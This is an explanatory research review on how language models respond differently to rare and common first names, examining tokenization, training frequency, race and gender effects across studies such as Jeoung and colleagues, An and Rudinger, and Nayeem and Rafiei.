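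Two lists of names can have the same accuracy but different agreement. For example, a model might answer two questions about 200 names on each list. With the common names, it answers one question correctly for every name and gives the same wrong answer to the other for every name, so it is right half the time and its agreement is 1. With the rare names, it answers each question correctly for 100 names and gives the same wrong answer for the other 100. It is still right half the time, but its agreement is about 0.5. In this example, the answer for a person with a rare name depends on which rare name they have.

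### Small differences after fine-tuning

Each effect is the score for the common names minus the score for the rare names, all divided by the score for the rare names. A positive effect on agreement means the model answered more consistently across the common names. The table gives the results after fine-tuning. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lists did not really differ.

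| Common names compared with rare ones | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, all names | 0.002 (0.956) | 0.007 (0.841) | 0.004 (0.884) |
| Agreement, all names | 0.013 (0.02) | 0.022 (<0.001) | 0.012 (0.02) |
| Agreement, men's names | 0.017 (0.028) | 0.027 (<0.001) | 0.015 (0.052) |
| Agreement, women's names | 0.009 (0.262) | 0.016 (0.240) | 0.010 (0.036) |

The models made about as many errors with the rare names as with the common ones, but their answers varied slightly more across the rare names. Swapping men's names for women's had no significant effect on either measure.

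The differences in agreement are small. Jeoung and colleagues plot agreement on a scale from about 0.8 to 0.95. If BERT's agreement across rare names were 0.90, an effect of 0.022 would put the common names at 0.92. At those levels, if every question had one popular answer and one alternative, BERT would choose the alternative for an average of 10.5 of the 200 rare names and 8.3 of the 200 common ones.

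BERT's result is also the only one clearly too strong to be chance. The study made 12 comparisons of agreement after fine-tuning, and a standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.004. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa miss this threshold, although their effects are in the same direction as BERT's. All three models were tested on the same questions about the same names, so their results aren't independent.

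Jeoung and colleagues conclude that a model's mistakes tend to be more varied when they are about someone with a rare name. The agreement score can't establish this, because it covers correct and incorrect answers together. A model that switched between the right answer and a single wrong one would also have low agreement.

Changing the pronouns mattered about as much for common names as for rare ones. After fine-tuning, the indirect effects were 0.052 and 0.053 in GPT-2, 0.047 and 0.039 in BERT, and 0.037 and 0.031 in RoBERTa. If the models relied more on the pronoun when they had learned little about a name, we would expect larger effects for rare names. But "he" clashes more with Mary than with Andrine, which could hide this pattern. In every model, the effect was about three times as large for women's names as for men's (0.063 against 0.025 in BERT, for example), a difference the researchers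 do not discuss.

### Why the results before fine-tuning say little

Before fine-tuning, BERT had by far the largest direct effects in the study. The difference in errors was 0.258 for all names and 0.275 for men's names alone, both with p-values below 0.001. By the formula as printed, BERT made about 26% more errors with the common names overall. GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed no significant difference between common and rare names.

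At that stage, the answer layer had random weights. It scored each answer by multiplying the entries of BERT's vector by these weights and adding up the products. The same weights with every sign reversed were an equally likely starting point, and would have made the highest-scoring answer the lowest-scoring one. BERT's answers, and the names for which they were correct, therefore depended on chance. The low p-value shows that this particular random layer responded differently to the two lists, but another random layer could have favoured the common names.

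Agreement before fine-tuning is a little more informative, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The effects were 0.058 in BERT, 0.048 in RoBERTa and almost exactly zero in GPT-2. If the vectors that reach the answer layer vary more across rare names, even a random layer will tend to give more varied answers for those names. But each figure depends on one set of random weights.

### Similar to itself, or similar to other names

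To look for a cause, Jeoung and colleagues compared the embeddings of common and rare names in the fine-tuned GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between names was lowest in the first two layers and rose in the middle layers. In the last layer, the rare names were less similar to one another than the common names were. They concluded that rare names vary more and are "less contextualized", meaning that their vectors reflect less of the surrounding text.

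Wolfe and Caliskan also call rare names less contextualized, but their evidence is that rare names have higher similarity scores, including in GPT-2's last layer. The two findings seem to contradict each other because the studies print the same formula but average over different comparisons. Wolfe and Caliskan put one name into 1,000 sentences and compared its vectors with one another, which gives self-similarity. Jeoung and colleagues label their results "self-similar", but they compared the vectors of different names, which gives between-name similarity.

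Rare names can have high self-similarity and low between-name similarity at the same time. In this invented example, each vector has two entries, so its direction is a single angle:

| Name | Angle in sentence 1 | Angle in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrine | 0° | 6° |
| Leuvenia | 40° | 46° |
| Mary | 0° | 30° |
| Elizabeth | 10° | 40° |

Each rare name moves by 6° between the sentences, so its self-similarity is the cosine of 6°, or 0.99. Each common name moves by 30° and has a self-similarity of 0.87. But within either sentence, the two rare names are 40° apart, with a cosine of 0.77, while Mary and Elizabeth are 10° apart, with a cosine of 0.98.

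Low similarity between names doesn't justify the label "less contextualized", because only self-similarity measures how much a vector changes with its context. But similarity between names is more relevant to agreement, which compares the answers for different names to the same question.

The result conflicts with the prediction that rare names should be more alike as a group, which Zhou and colleagues confirmed for country names in BERT. The conflict may come from the method Jeoung and colleagues used to combine the pieces of split names, which they do not state. Zhou and colleagues found that split country names were more alike than whole ones when they averaged the pieces, but less alike when they used only the first piece. In GPT-2, the vector at the first piece of Andrine is a vector for "And" and can't reflect the letters that follow. Vectors for such fragments would probably vary more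 than vectors for whole names, whatever the model had learned about the names.

GPT-2's last layer is also a poor place to study a name. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that in models trained to predict the next word, the upper layers lose information about the text so far and form predictions about the next word. Wolfe and Caliskan cite this problem and take their bias scores for GPT-2 from layer 7, where the vectors best matched human ratings of how pleasant words are. Fine-tuning may have changed the last layer, but its vectors could still mostly reflect GPT-2's predictions of the next word. Those predictions are probably similar after James and Robert, and less similar after Navajo and the fragment "And".

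The differences are also small, which adds to the uncertainty. Jeoung and colleagues plot the cosines on a scale from 0.96 to 1, and Ethayarajh found that even random words in GPT-2's last layer have an average cosine of nearly 1. A small gap can be real in such a layer, but one or a few extreme entries in the vectors could also produce it. A simple way to check the result would be to standardize the vectors by subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation before calculating the cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this largely corrects for extreme entries.

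### Two measures that are really one

Jeoung and colleagues found the same trend with linear CKA as with cosine similarity, and took this as a sign that the trend is robust. They print this formula, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings of two names:

‖xⱼᵀxᵢ‖² / (‖xᵢᵀxᵢ‖ × ‖xⱼᵀxⱼ‖)

Kornblith and colleagues defined linear CKA for two tables with many examples each. With two single vectors, xⱼᵀxᵢ is just one number, the sum of the products of matching entries. Likewise, xᵢᵀxᵢ is the squared length of xᵢ. The formula then becomes:

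(xᵢ · xⱼ)² / (|xᵢ|² × |xⱼ|²) = cos²(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), CKA is 24²/(25 × 25) = 0.9216, the square of their cosine, 0.96. The published plots fit this, since the lowest mark is 0.96 on the cosine scale and 0.92 on the CKA scale.

This version of CKA squares the cosines, which doesn't change their order when they are positive. Any gap in the cosines will therefore also appear in CKA, so the second plot adds no evidence. The calculation also omits linear CKA's subtraction of column averages. With a single example per table, that subtraction would leave only zeros.

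### Which neurons respond

In the last analysis, Jeoung and colleagues recorded how strongly each neuron in the feed-forward blocks of the fine-tuned GPT-2 responded to each token. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns without negative values. Each pattern is a group of neurons that tend to respond together. They coloured each token by the group that responded to it.

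The researchers illustrate the result with the party question and eight names. Mary, Elizabeth, James and Robert activated the same groups of neurons, while the four rare names activated other groups and were split into pieces. The researchers say this does not explain the different answers.

The difference in neurons may simply reflect the difference in tokens. GPT-2 receives Andrine as "And" and "rine", and Windfield as "Wind" and "field". We would expect "And" and "Wind" to activate different neurons from Mary even if GPT-2 later represented all the names equally well. A fairer comparison would use rare names that are single tokens, or common names artificially split into several tokens.

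### Rare as a name, familiar as a word

Navajo, one of the four rare names in that example, is the name of a Native American people and their language. Few parents have chosen it for a child, but it is fairly common in American writing. GPT-2's tokenizer splits it at the start of the text but keeps it whole later in the question, so the model was probably trained on it many times as a single token. It rarely appeared in the training text as a man's first name.

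The paper also lists Leuven, a Belgian city, among the rare names. This seems to be a mistake, since the tokens printed in the example spell Leuvenia. Even so, a list of the rarest birth names is likely to contain other words familiar as places, surnames or objects. If GPT-2 represents Navajo as a people and Windfield as a kind of field, their vectors will differ for reasons that have little to do with training frequency. A count of each name in the models' training text, like the one Wolfe and Caliskan made, would identify some of these cases, and checking how often each word refers to a person would identify more.

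The names on the rare list are also extremely rare. Far more than 200 names are probably at or near the Social Security data's minimum of five occurrences, so the choice among them may have been arbitrary. If five people had each name, the list would represent 1,000 people born over 139 years. Lakisha and Nichelle are much more common than the listed names, so the study is weak evidence about the names that researchers usually use to test for racial bias. Jeoung and colleagues acknowledge that a different cutoff could change the results, and that they used only one dataset. The choice of questions could matter a great deal, since *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* found that newer models' preferences between names depend heavily on the sentence.

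### Does the gap explain the answers?

The gap in GPT-2's vectors accompanies the divergent answers, but this evidence doesn't show that it causes them. Some difference in the vectors must be involved, because a model that computed identical vectors for every name would always give the same answer. But the gap that Jeoung and colleagues report may not be able to affect the answer. The last layer's vectors go only to the answer layer. If the answer layer uses only the vector at the end of the text, as is usual for GPT-type models, the last-layer vector at the name's position can't affect the answer. The name could then affect the answer only through its vectors in earlier layers, where the researchers don't report that rare names are less alike.

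The evidence about vectors and the evidence about answers also come mostly from different models. BERT had the largest and most reliable difference in agreement, but the researchers examined only GPT-2's embeddings.

The names in the fine-tuning data are another possible cause. The most common tenth of American first names accounts for 97% of the name occurrences in Social IQa's training questions, so the models practiced answering questions about people called James or Mary but had almost no practice with names like Andrine. This could make answers less consistent for rare names even if the models represented all names equally well before fine-tuning. Splitting names into pieces could also contribute, because each extra piece moves the rest of the question to later positions, which may change which answer the model chooses when two have nearly equal scores.

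Comparing individual names would help choose between these explanations. If unusual vectors cause unusual answers, the rare names whose middle-layer vectors are furthest from the others should most often get an answer that differs from the majority answer. This pattern should hold among names with the same number of tokens, and replacing the vectors of one of these names with those of a more typical name should restore the majority answer. Fine-tuning the models again with common and rare names in equal numbers would show how much of the inconsistency came from the Social IQa questions.

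## Separating popularity and token count from race and gender

Jeoung and colleagues could not separate the effect of rarity from those of token count and race. An and Rudinger sorted names by race, gender and token count, and found that each affects which mistakes a model makes. A 2026 study of choices between two names found a preference for popular names but no sign that token count matters. Neither of these last two studies controlled for training frequency. When a third experiment, on ranking résumés, varied frequency, the models' preference for White names changed to a preference for Black names.

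### Counting which wrong answers succeed

An and Rudinger divided names from the voter files into 24 subgroups, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders, and one, two or three BERT tokens. They took 30 names from every subgroup except two, because they found only seven three-token names for Asian men and 19 for Asian women. This gave them 686 names.

Like Jeoung and colleagues, they used questions from Social IQa, but they generated new wrong answers, called distractors, by having RoBERTa replace up to three tokens of the correct answer. In an example from An (2025), *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Tanisha has made a career out of crafting furniture. The method turned the correct description of her, "dedicated to her dreams", into "married to a farmer" and "addicted with these dreams". Fifty original questions yielded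 about 4.8 million new ones.

The researchers then put each name into the questions and calculated a success rate for every pair of a word and a name:

success rate = distractors containing the word that the model chose / all distractors containing the word

When the question used the name Nichelle, BERT wrongly chose 183 of the 5,457 distractors containing "violent", a success rate of about 3.4% (the paper prints 3.28%). A name's success-rate vector lists its rates for all 736 words that occurred in enough distractors. Unlike an embedding, which is part of the model's internal state, this vector describes the model's behaviour.

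To compare two subgroups, An and Rudinger picked three names at random from each and averaged the vectors within each subgroup. They then assigned every name in both subgroups to the nearer average and counted how many assignments were correct. In an invented example with only two words, "violent" and "quiet", the averages are (3.4, 2.0) for one subgroup and (2.6, 3.0) for the other. A name with rates of (3.2, 2.2) is 0.28 from the first average and 1.0 from the second, so it goes to the first subgroup.

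If a model ignored names, accuracy should be close to 0.5, though slightly higher in practice because the six names used to compute the averages will nearly always be closest to their own group's average. With 30 names per subgroup, these six and half of the other 54 give an accuracy of 33/60, or 0.55. A permutation test corrects for this. The researchers shuffled the names into two random groups, repeated the procedure 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled groups scored higher than the real ones.

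### Three properties, each with an effect

In BERT, almost every pair of subgroups could be separated with accuracy close to 1, and nearly all the p-values were below 0.001. Single-token names of Black women and White women separated perfectly, so race mattered even when gender and token count were the same. Single-token names of White men and White women separated with more than 80% accuracy. Token count also mattered. For example, Black women's names with one token produced different mistakes from those with three. However, BERT treated single-token names of Asian men and Asian women alike.

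Two groups can be perfectly separated even when the difference between them is small. In an earlier experiment with the same method, An found that "violent" had a success rate 3.9% higher for Black women's names than for White women's. That difference is relative, so at a rate of about 3.3% it is only 0.13 percentage points. If two groups differed by 0.13 points on every word, and names within each group varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, one word would identify a name's group only 59% of the time. All 736 words together would identify it about 99% of the time if they varied independently. They don't, because one distractor contains several of them, but the test can clearly detect differences too small to matter to any one person.

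The direction of the differences is more worrying than their size. In the same experiment, the words that worked better with Black women's names included "dead" and "violent", while those that worked better with White women's names included "outgoing" and "funny". However, the experiment did not match the two lists of names on frequency or token count.

The results were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. An and Rudinger suggest that different tokenizers and training data may be responsible. The samples for these models were also smaller, with only eight to 12 names in four of the eight single-token subgroups. The way they counted tokens may be another reason. They list Nancy as two tokens, which is true only when no space precedes it. If they counted every name that way, some of their split names were single tokens in parts of the questions, which would have made the two groups less distinct.

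### Frequency remains mixed in

An and Rudinger did not balance training frequency. They coloured a plot of the success-rate vectors by frequency and saw weak clustering, but they did not test whether frequency has a separate effect. The difference between single-token and split names could therefore come from either tokenization or frequency. Part of the racial difference could also come from frequency, if White single-token names occur more often in text than Black ones.

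Comparing two-token with three-token names avoids much of this problem, because An and Rudinger found that names with two or more tokens had similar frequencies. A difference between Black women's two-token and three-token names would be better evidence for an effect of token count. BERT separated nearly all pairs of subgroups, so it probably separated most such pairs. But frequencies that look similar on average can still differ between particular subgroups, and An and Rudinger did not match individual names by frequency.

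The earlier experiment gives another hint that token count matters. An used an algorithm to sort names into two clusters without group labels. The clusters matched gender 98% of the time for White names but only 58% for Black names, barely better than chance. Those lists mixed names of different token counts. If token count affected the results for Black names more than gender did, the algorithm would have split those names by token count instead of gender. This would explain why gender differences were clearer once An and Rudinger held token count fixed, although they also used different names and a different test.

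### Balancing the names during fine-tuning

The original Social IQa training questions mostly contain common names, so the differences could have arisen during fine-tuning. An and Rudinger tested this with counterfactual data augmentation, adding copies of the questions with the names replaced at random so that every race, gender and token count appeared equally often. The data grew 16-fold, to more than 500,000 questions, or roughly 800 per name.

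BERT fine-tuned on these questions still separated the subgroups. An and Rudinger conclude that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, contributes to the differences and that fine-tuning doesn't easily undo them. This fits how fine-tuning works, since it changes the model when a name leads to a wrong answer on a training question but doesn't require the name's vectors to match those of other names. A remaining difference can show up on unfamiliar answers such as "married to a farmer".

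Balanced fine-tuning may still have helped. The researchers report whether the subgroups remained separable, but not how far apart they were. The classifier could have scored far above chance even if fine-tuning had halved every difference in success rates.

Other remedies also did little to reduce separability. In An's tests of four debiasing methods in several versions, the accuracy for separating White women's names from Black women's stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.90 for the original model. One method removes the directions in BERT's vectors that a linear classifier can use to predict gender, but it raised the accuracy for separating Black men's names from Black women's from 0.58 to 0.90.

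Jeoung and colleagues advise adding more diverse first names to datasets. Given these results, adding them only during fine-tuning may be too late to make a model treat all names alike. Wolfe and Caliskan advise including more text about minority groups during pretraining, which the experiment did not change.

### Swapping names before pretraining

An (2025) considered it an open question whether swapping names in the pretraining text would work better. The most relevant experiment is by Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. They trained a model to rewrite references to gender, race and age, including names, and to adjust the rest of the passage to match. In one example, Queen Victoria becomes King Victor and "her mother" becomes "his mother". They applied this model to RoBERTa's training text and pretrained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result.

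FairBERTa showed less gender bias than RoBERTa on most measures, but the results for race were mixed. When both models were trained on 160 gigabytes of text, FairBERTa showed racial bias in 27.6% of comparisons on one benchmark, slightly less than RoBERTa's 28.4%. On another benchmark, where the ideal result is 50%, FairBERTa scored the more stereotypical of two sentences about race higher 57.6% of the time, compared with 53.9% for RoBERTa.

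Qian and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on original and rewritten data for five language tasks. The table gives the average share of answers that changed when they rewrote the demographic references in the test questions:

| Pretraining text | Original fine-tuning data | Rewritten fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB, original | 4.75% | 4.08% |
| 16 GB, rewritten | 4.25% | 3.39% |
| 160 GB, original | 4.66% | 3.23% |
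| 160 GB, rewritten | 3.57% | 3.19% |

With 160 gigabytes of pretraining text, fine-tuning on rewritten data alone achieved nearly the full reduction. This need not conflict with An and Rudinger's finding, because the two studies measure different things. Balanced fine-tuning can prevent many changed answers on ordinary questions and still leave small differences that a classifier can detect across 736 words. Qian and colleagues also used the same rewriting model to prepare the training data and the test, so the remedy may look more effective than it would be against other changes.

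In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) repeated the pretraining experiment on a small scale, training a BERT-like model on about 100 million words. They used the same rewriting model, which in one example changes Catherine to Cameron and "she" to "he". The newly trained model showed less bias on two benchmarks of stereotypical sentences and performed slightly better on language tests. The rewriting changed gender in 79% of text chunks but race in only 5.9%, so the experiment provides little evidence about racial bias.

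Neither pretraining study compared common names with rare ones, or single-token names with names split into several tokens. Both changed pronouns and other words along with the names, so the change in names may not have caused the improvement. Rewriting the text would make some rare names more frequent, but they would remain split unless the developers also built a new tokenizer from the rewritten text.

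Researchers could use that limitation in an experiment. To isolate the effect of frequency, they could raise the frequency of some rare names, keep the tokenizer the same, and calculate success-rate vectors for the resulting model. They could then repeat the training with a tokenizer that keeps those names whole to isolate the effect of token count. Trhlik and colleagues needed just over 30 GPU-hours per training run, so the experiment would require a modest amount of compute.

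### Choosing between two popular names

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested popularity more directly. They gave models sentences with a blank, such as one about a person who just celebrated a 45th birthday, and asked which of two names fitted better. The names came from lists of the 500 most popular names for each gender among Americans born in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the pairs had the same gender but different decades, and the other half had the same decade but different genders. Each model completed 30 sentences for each of 2,000 pairs, giving 300,000 answers in total across the models.

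The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the log-odds of choosing the second name. A coefficient of c means that a one-unit increase in a property multiplies the odds by e^c, so a coefficient of 0 means no effect. The table also gives the models' tendency to choose whichever name came first.

| Model | Popularity | White association | Odds in favour of the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.58 | 0.18 | 22.1 |
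| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.19 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 2.5 |

All five models preferred more popular names, though Llama's preference was very slight. The coefficients for White association were smaller than those for popularity in Phi and Mistral, about the same in Qwen, and slightly negative in Gemma and Llama. With all other terms at zero, Phi would choose the second name 4.3% of the time, and one more unit of popularity would raise this to 7.5%. In Llama, the same change would raise it from 28.7% to 29.4%. The paper doesn't define the unit of popularity. It also reports the coefficients without margins of error, so Llama's popularity coefficient may not differ from zero.

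It is also unclear which models the researchers tested. The abstract mentions six, but the tables list five, and only five fits the total of 300,000 answers. The model list includes Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and Gemma 2 with two billion, while the results are for Llama 3.1 with eight billion and Gemma 2 with nine billion. Llama had the smallest popularity effect, but that result may come from either a very small model or a medium-sized one. All are open models from 2024, so they may not behave like the leading models of late 2026.

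Popularity here means the number of babies given a name, not how often the name appears in the training data. The two can differ, particularly for children born in the 2010s, who have had little time to appear in news reports or biographies. Four of the five models also preferred names from the 1980s, which may be partly because those names appear more often in the training data. A simpler explanation is that many of the sentences describe adults doing things like filing taxes or saving for retirement.

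Every name was on a top-500 list, so the study compared very popular names with moderately popular ones. It included no names as rare as Andrine or Windfield from Jeoung and colleagues' list. The preference for popular names may be stronger when the alternative is rare, but the regression can't show this.

There is much less evidence on token count. Bhetwal and colleagues plotted the average number of tokens against how often models chose a name, saw no trend, and left token count out of the regression. But the lack of a trend doesn't rule out an effect, because other preferences can hide it. The models favoured women's names, which tend to have more tokens, and popular names, which tend to have fewer, so these preferences push the average in opposite directions. Including token count in the regression would have separated its effect from theirs.

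### Résumés with more and less frequent names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested what happens to a racial preference when the names' frequencies change, which neither of the previous studies shows. They used three embedding models based on Mistral 7B, each of which turns a whole text into one vector. The researchers added names to 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions by cosine similarity, and selected the most similar 10% for each job. They then tested, for each model and each of nine occupations, whether some groups' names appeared among the selected résumés more often than chance would explain.

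The researchers estimated training frequency from Dolma, a public collection of about three trillion tokens, because Mistral's training data is not public. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names, roughly the ratio of White to Black people in the US population. The models favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The 8.6% figure is impossible with the stated 27 tests, since two tests would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%. When the researchers replaced the White names with others about as frequent as the Black men's names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

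An auditor could therefore find opposite racial biases in the same model, depending on which White names were on the list. But the lists differ in more than frequency. The first list of White men's names includes John, Kevin and Nicholas, while the second includes Timmy, Scotty, Donny and Wilbert. A preference against nicknames or old-fashioned names on a résumé could produce the same reversal. The second list of White women's names also includes Elmer, which is usually a man's name. Token counts probably changed too, since rarer names are more likely to be split into several tokens.

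Comparisons within the main experiment also suggest that frequency is not the whole explanation. The ratios below compare the median frequencies of the names that Wilson and Caliskan list for each group.

| First group / second group | Frequency ratio | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men / Black men | 5.5 | 100% | 0% |
| White women / Black women | 20 | 48.1% | 25.9% |
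| Black women / Black men | 0.27 | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White women / White men | 1.0 | 25.9% | 18.5% |

Frequency alone can't explain the outcome, so race and gender, or something else associated with the names, must matter as well. If only frequency mattered, White women's advantage over Black women would be the largest, but it was much smaller than White men's advantage over Black men, even though the frequency gap between the women's names was nearly four times as wide as the gap between the men's. Black women's names also did better than Black men's despite being rarer.

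The frequencies are rough because they are counts of strings in Dolma, not of people. "May" occurs about 281 million times, more than "John" with 222 million, but mostly as a month or a verb. Every applicant had the surname Williams, so Wilson and Caliskan also counted the full names. "May Williams" occurs 4,494 times and "John Williams" 643,330 times. John Williams is also a famous film composer, so the applicant's name may have activated the model's associations with the composer.

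Results from chat models make it even less likely that frequency alone determines who benefits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models that gave yes-or-no decisions on résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that favoured White applicants and the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. Minority names and women's names are rarer in most text, so a general penalty for rare names would have favoured White and male applicants. The paper suggests that alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, shifts preferences towards minority and female candidates. Such training could outweigh an effect of frequency without removing it from the vectors.

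### Why the results for token count differ

An and Rudinger found a clear effect of token count and Bhetwal and colleagues found none, but both could be right. An and Rudinger's success-rate vectors capture any change in a model's mistakes, while Bhetwal and colleagues' test captures only whether the model prefers one of two names. If splitting a name made BERT more likely to make mistakes involving "violent" and less likely to make mistakes involving "arrogant", the name's vector would change, but BERT might not choose the name more or less often overall. Token count could therefore affect what a model associates with people without affecting how often it selects them.

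The range of names also differs. An and Rudinger deliberately included as many three-token names as single-token ones. Names on a top-500 list are mostly short or frequent, and newer tokenizers can represent more of them as a single token because their vocabularies are larger (256,000 tokens for Gemma 2, compared with about 30,000 for BERT). If nearly all the names in a test have one or two tokens, an effect of token count would be hard to detect.

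The apparent effect in BERT could also come partly from training frequency, which is higher for single-token names. Top-500 names vary less in frequency, so frequency would contribute less to the effect among them. Alternatively, newer and larger models may combine the pieces of a name more reliably than BERT does. Nayeem and Rafiei's matched pairs of single-token and split names help with this question because they come from newer models.

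Running both tests on the same names would show which explanation is right. Researchers could add three-token names to the forced choices and include token count and training frequency in the regression. They could also calculate success-rate vectors for the top-500 names in one of the newer models. If the vectors still differed by token count but the choices did not, the two studies would be measuring different effects of splitting a name into tokens.

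## Matched one-token and split names in models of 2026

BERT made different mistakes about people depending on how many tokens their names had. To look for such effects in newer models, Nayeem and Rafiei first surveyed which names 12 current tokenizers keep whole. They then built 200 pairs of similar names, one a single token and the other split. Their method, NameTrace, measures which adjectives a middle layer of a model favours for each name. Single-token names scored higher on average for promise, competence and trustworthiness in that layer, but the difference in competence was reversed at the output.

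### Which names current tokenizers keep whole

The survey covers 497,583 single-word first names from Florida's voter registrations of June 2022 and from state baby-name records. Only 23,095 (4.6%) are single tokens in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, and 4,052 (0.8%) are single tokens in all 12. The number of single-token names ranges from 4,998 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya Expanse. The 12 tokenizers produce only eight distinct sets of single-token names, because GPT-4, OLMo 3 and Phi-4 share one set, and GPT-5 and two gpt-oss models share another.

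These counts are generous because Nayeem and Rafiei counted a name as whole if any of eight versions, which varied in capitalization and in whether a space came first, was a single token. A name like Grace could qualify through the ordinary word "grace". In running text, a first name usually has a capital letter and follows a space. Counting only that version lowers the total to 14,528 for Aya and from 9,131 to 5,148 for Llama 3.1. For DeepSeek the total is zero, which the researchers don't explain. This is probably an error, since a vocabulary with thousands of names in other versions is unlikely to have none in the most common one.

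The comparisons between groups used 7,469 names. Each name had at least 100 voters, and at least 70% of its bearers belonged to one racial group and one gender.

| Group | Names | Whole in at least one tokenizer | Whole in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
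| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The 2026 models keep White men's names whole most often and Black women's least often, as BERT did. Black men's names now rank much lower than in the 2021 study, where BERT kept them whole nearly as often as White men's. The change may be due to the older list, which was a small sample of mostly common names.

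Nayeem and Rafiei then used a regression to adjust for each name's length and number of bearers. The odds that at least one tokenizer keeps a name whole were 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. Compared with White names, the odds were 0.42 times as high for Black names, 0.47 for Hispanic names and 1.55 for Asian names. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 3.36 times the odds is not 3.36 times the probability. For example, 25.7% of the women's names were whole in at least one tokenizer, which gives odds of 0.257/0.743 = 0.35. Multiplying by 3.36 gives odds of 1.16, or a probability of 54%, about twice the women's 25.7%.

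A tokenizer has no information about race or gender, so the remaining differences must come from the text used to build its vocabulary. Men's names may appear in writing more often than women's names that are equally common, or they may more often also be surnames. Asian names probably have an advantage because most people with those names live outside Florida, so a name with 100 Florida voters may belong to millions of people elsewhere and appear in a great deal of text.

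Even names that every tokenizer keeps whole have different vectors in different models. Nayeem and Rafiei took 7,460 names that are single tokens in all the open models they compared, and used linear CKA to check whether the same names lie close together in each model's input embeddings. The average score was 0.694 between models from the same family and 0.544 between models from different families. Two single-token names that are well matched in Llama may therefore be less well matched in Qwen.

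### Building the pairs

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 3B, which are open models with between three and eight billion parameters. In each pair, one name is a single token in all three models and the other has two or three tokens. Both belong to the same one of the eight groups in the table. To find similar names, Nayeem and Rafiei ranked the possible pairs by a score, with lower values for better matches:

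score = |difference in log(voters)| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

A name's race share is the proportion of its bearers who belong to its main racial group, and its gender share is the proportion who belong to its main gender. For example, suppose two invented names have 600 and 400 voters, six and seven letters, race shares of 0.90 and 0.84, gender shares of 0.99 and 0.97, and different first letters. Their score is 0.41 (voters) + 0.25 (length) + 0.09 (race share) + 0.03 (gender share) + 0.25 (first letter) = 1.03.

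The researchers kept the best 25 pairs in each group. They set no minimum standard for a match and do not report how similar the paired names were. Some groups had few single-token names to choose from. Only about 12 of the 879 Black women's names in the survey are a single token in all 12 tokenizers. The researchers required this in only three tokenizers, which left more candidates, but the matches may still be looser for this group than for White men. Single-token names tend to have more bearers, so in a loose match the single-token name will usually be the more common one.

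Close matches have a problem too, because Nayeem and Rafiei matched the names on voter counts, not on training frequency. If two names have the same number of voters and letters but only one has its own token, the most likely reason is that this name occurs more often in text, perhaps because it has a famous bearer, is also a surname or is popular outside Florida. Matching on voters therefore tends to select pairs that differ in training frequency as well as tokenization, and either difference could cause a gap between the paired names.

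Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, avoided this problem for strings in general. Byte pair encoding adds tokens to the vocabulary in order and stops at an arbitrary size, such as 32,000 tokens. Strings just before the cutoff have their own tokens, while those just after it don't, even though they are about as frequent. Any jump in probability at the cutoff is therefore an effect of having a token. Having a token made a string about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million.

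This shows that token count can affect how readily a model produces a string, even at equal frequency, but not that the model associates different traits with the string. Applying the design to names would be difficult because few names lie near any one cutoff. Researchers also need to know which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next. Developers rarely publish that information, so Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenizers and models.

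Another option is to give the model the same name twice, once whole and once artificially split, as Busigin and Pinter did with ordinary words. This holds the name and its training frequency fixed, but the model was trained on only one of the versions. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B can repeat words split in unusual ways but wrongly classifies them as misspelled. The model might therefore treat an artificially split Emily as a misspelling, which would be a different disadvantage from that of a name the tokenizer always splits.

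### Reading adjectives from a middle layer

Each prompt describes a decision, names a candidate, gives some facts about them and ends with "In one adjective, [name] seems". The decisions concern a graduate fellowship, a software internship, priority for a medical evaluation and a small-business loan. Each decision has three versions, with strong, borderline or weak evidence. The borderline internship applicant, for example, has a grade average of 3.1, basic Python experience, one class project and mixed interview notes. Only the name changes within each version.

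Nayeem and Rafiei take the vector at "seems" from a middle layer and convert it into probabilities for between eight and 12 adjectives, depending on the task. They then calculate a score:

S = sum over the adjectives of (probability × weight)

gap = S for the single-token name − S for the split name

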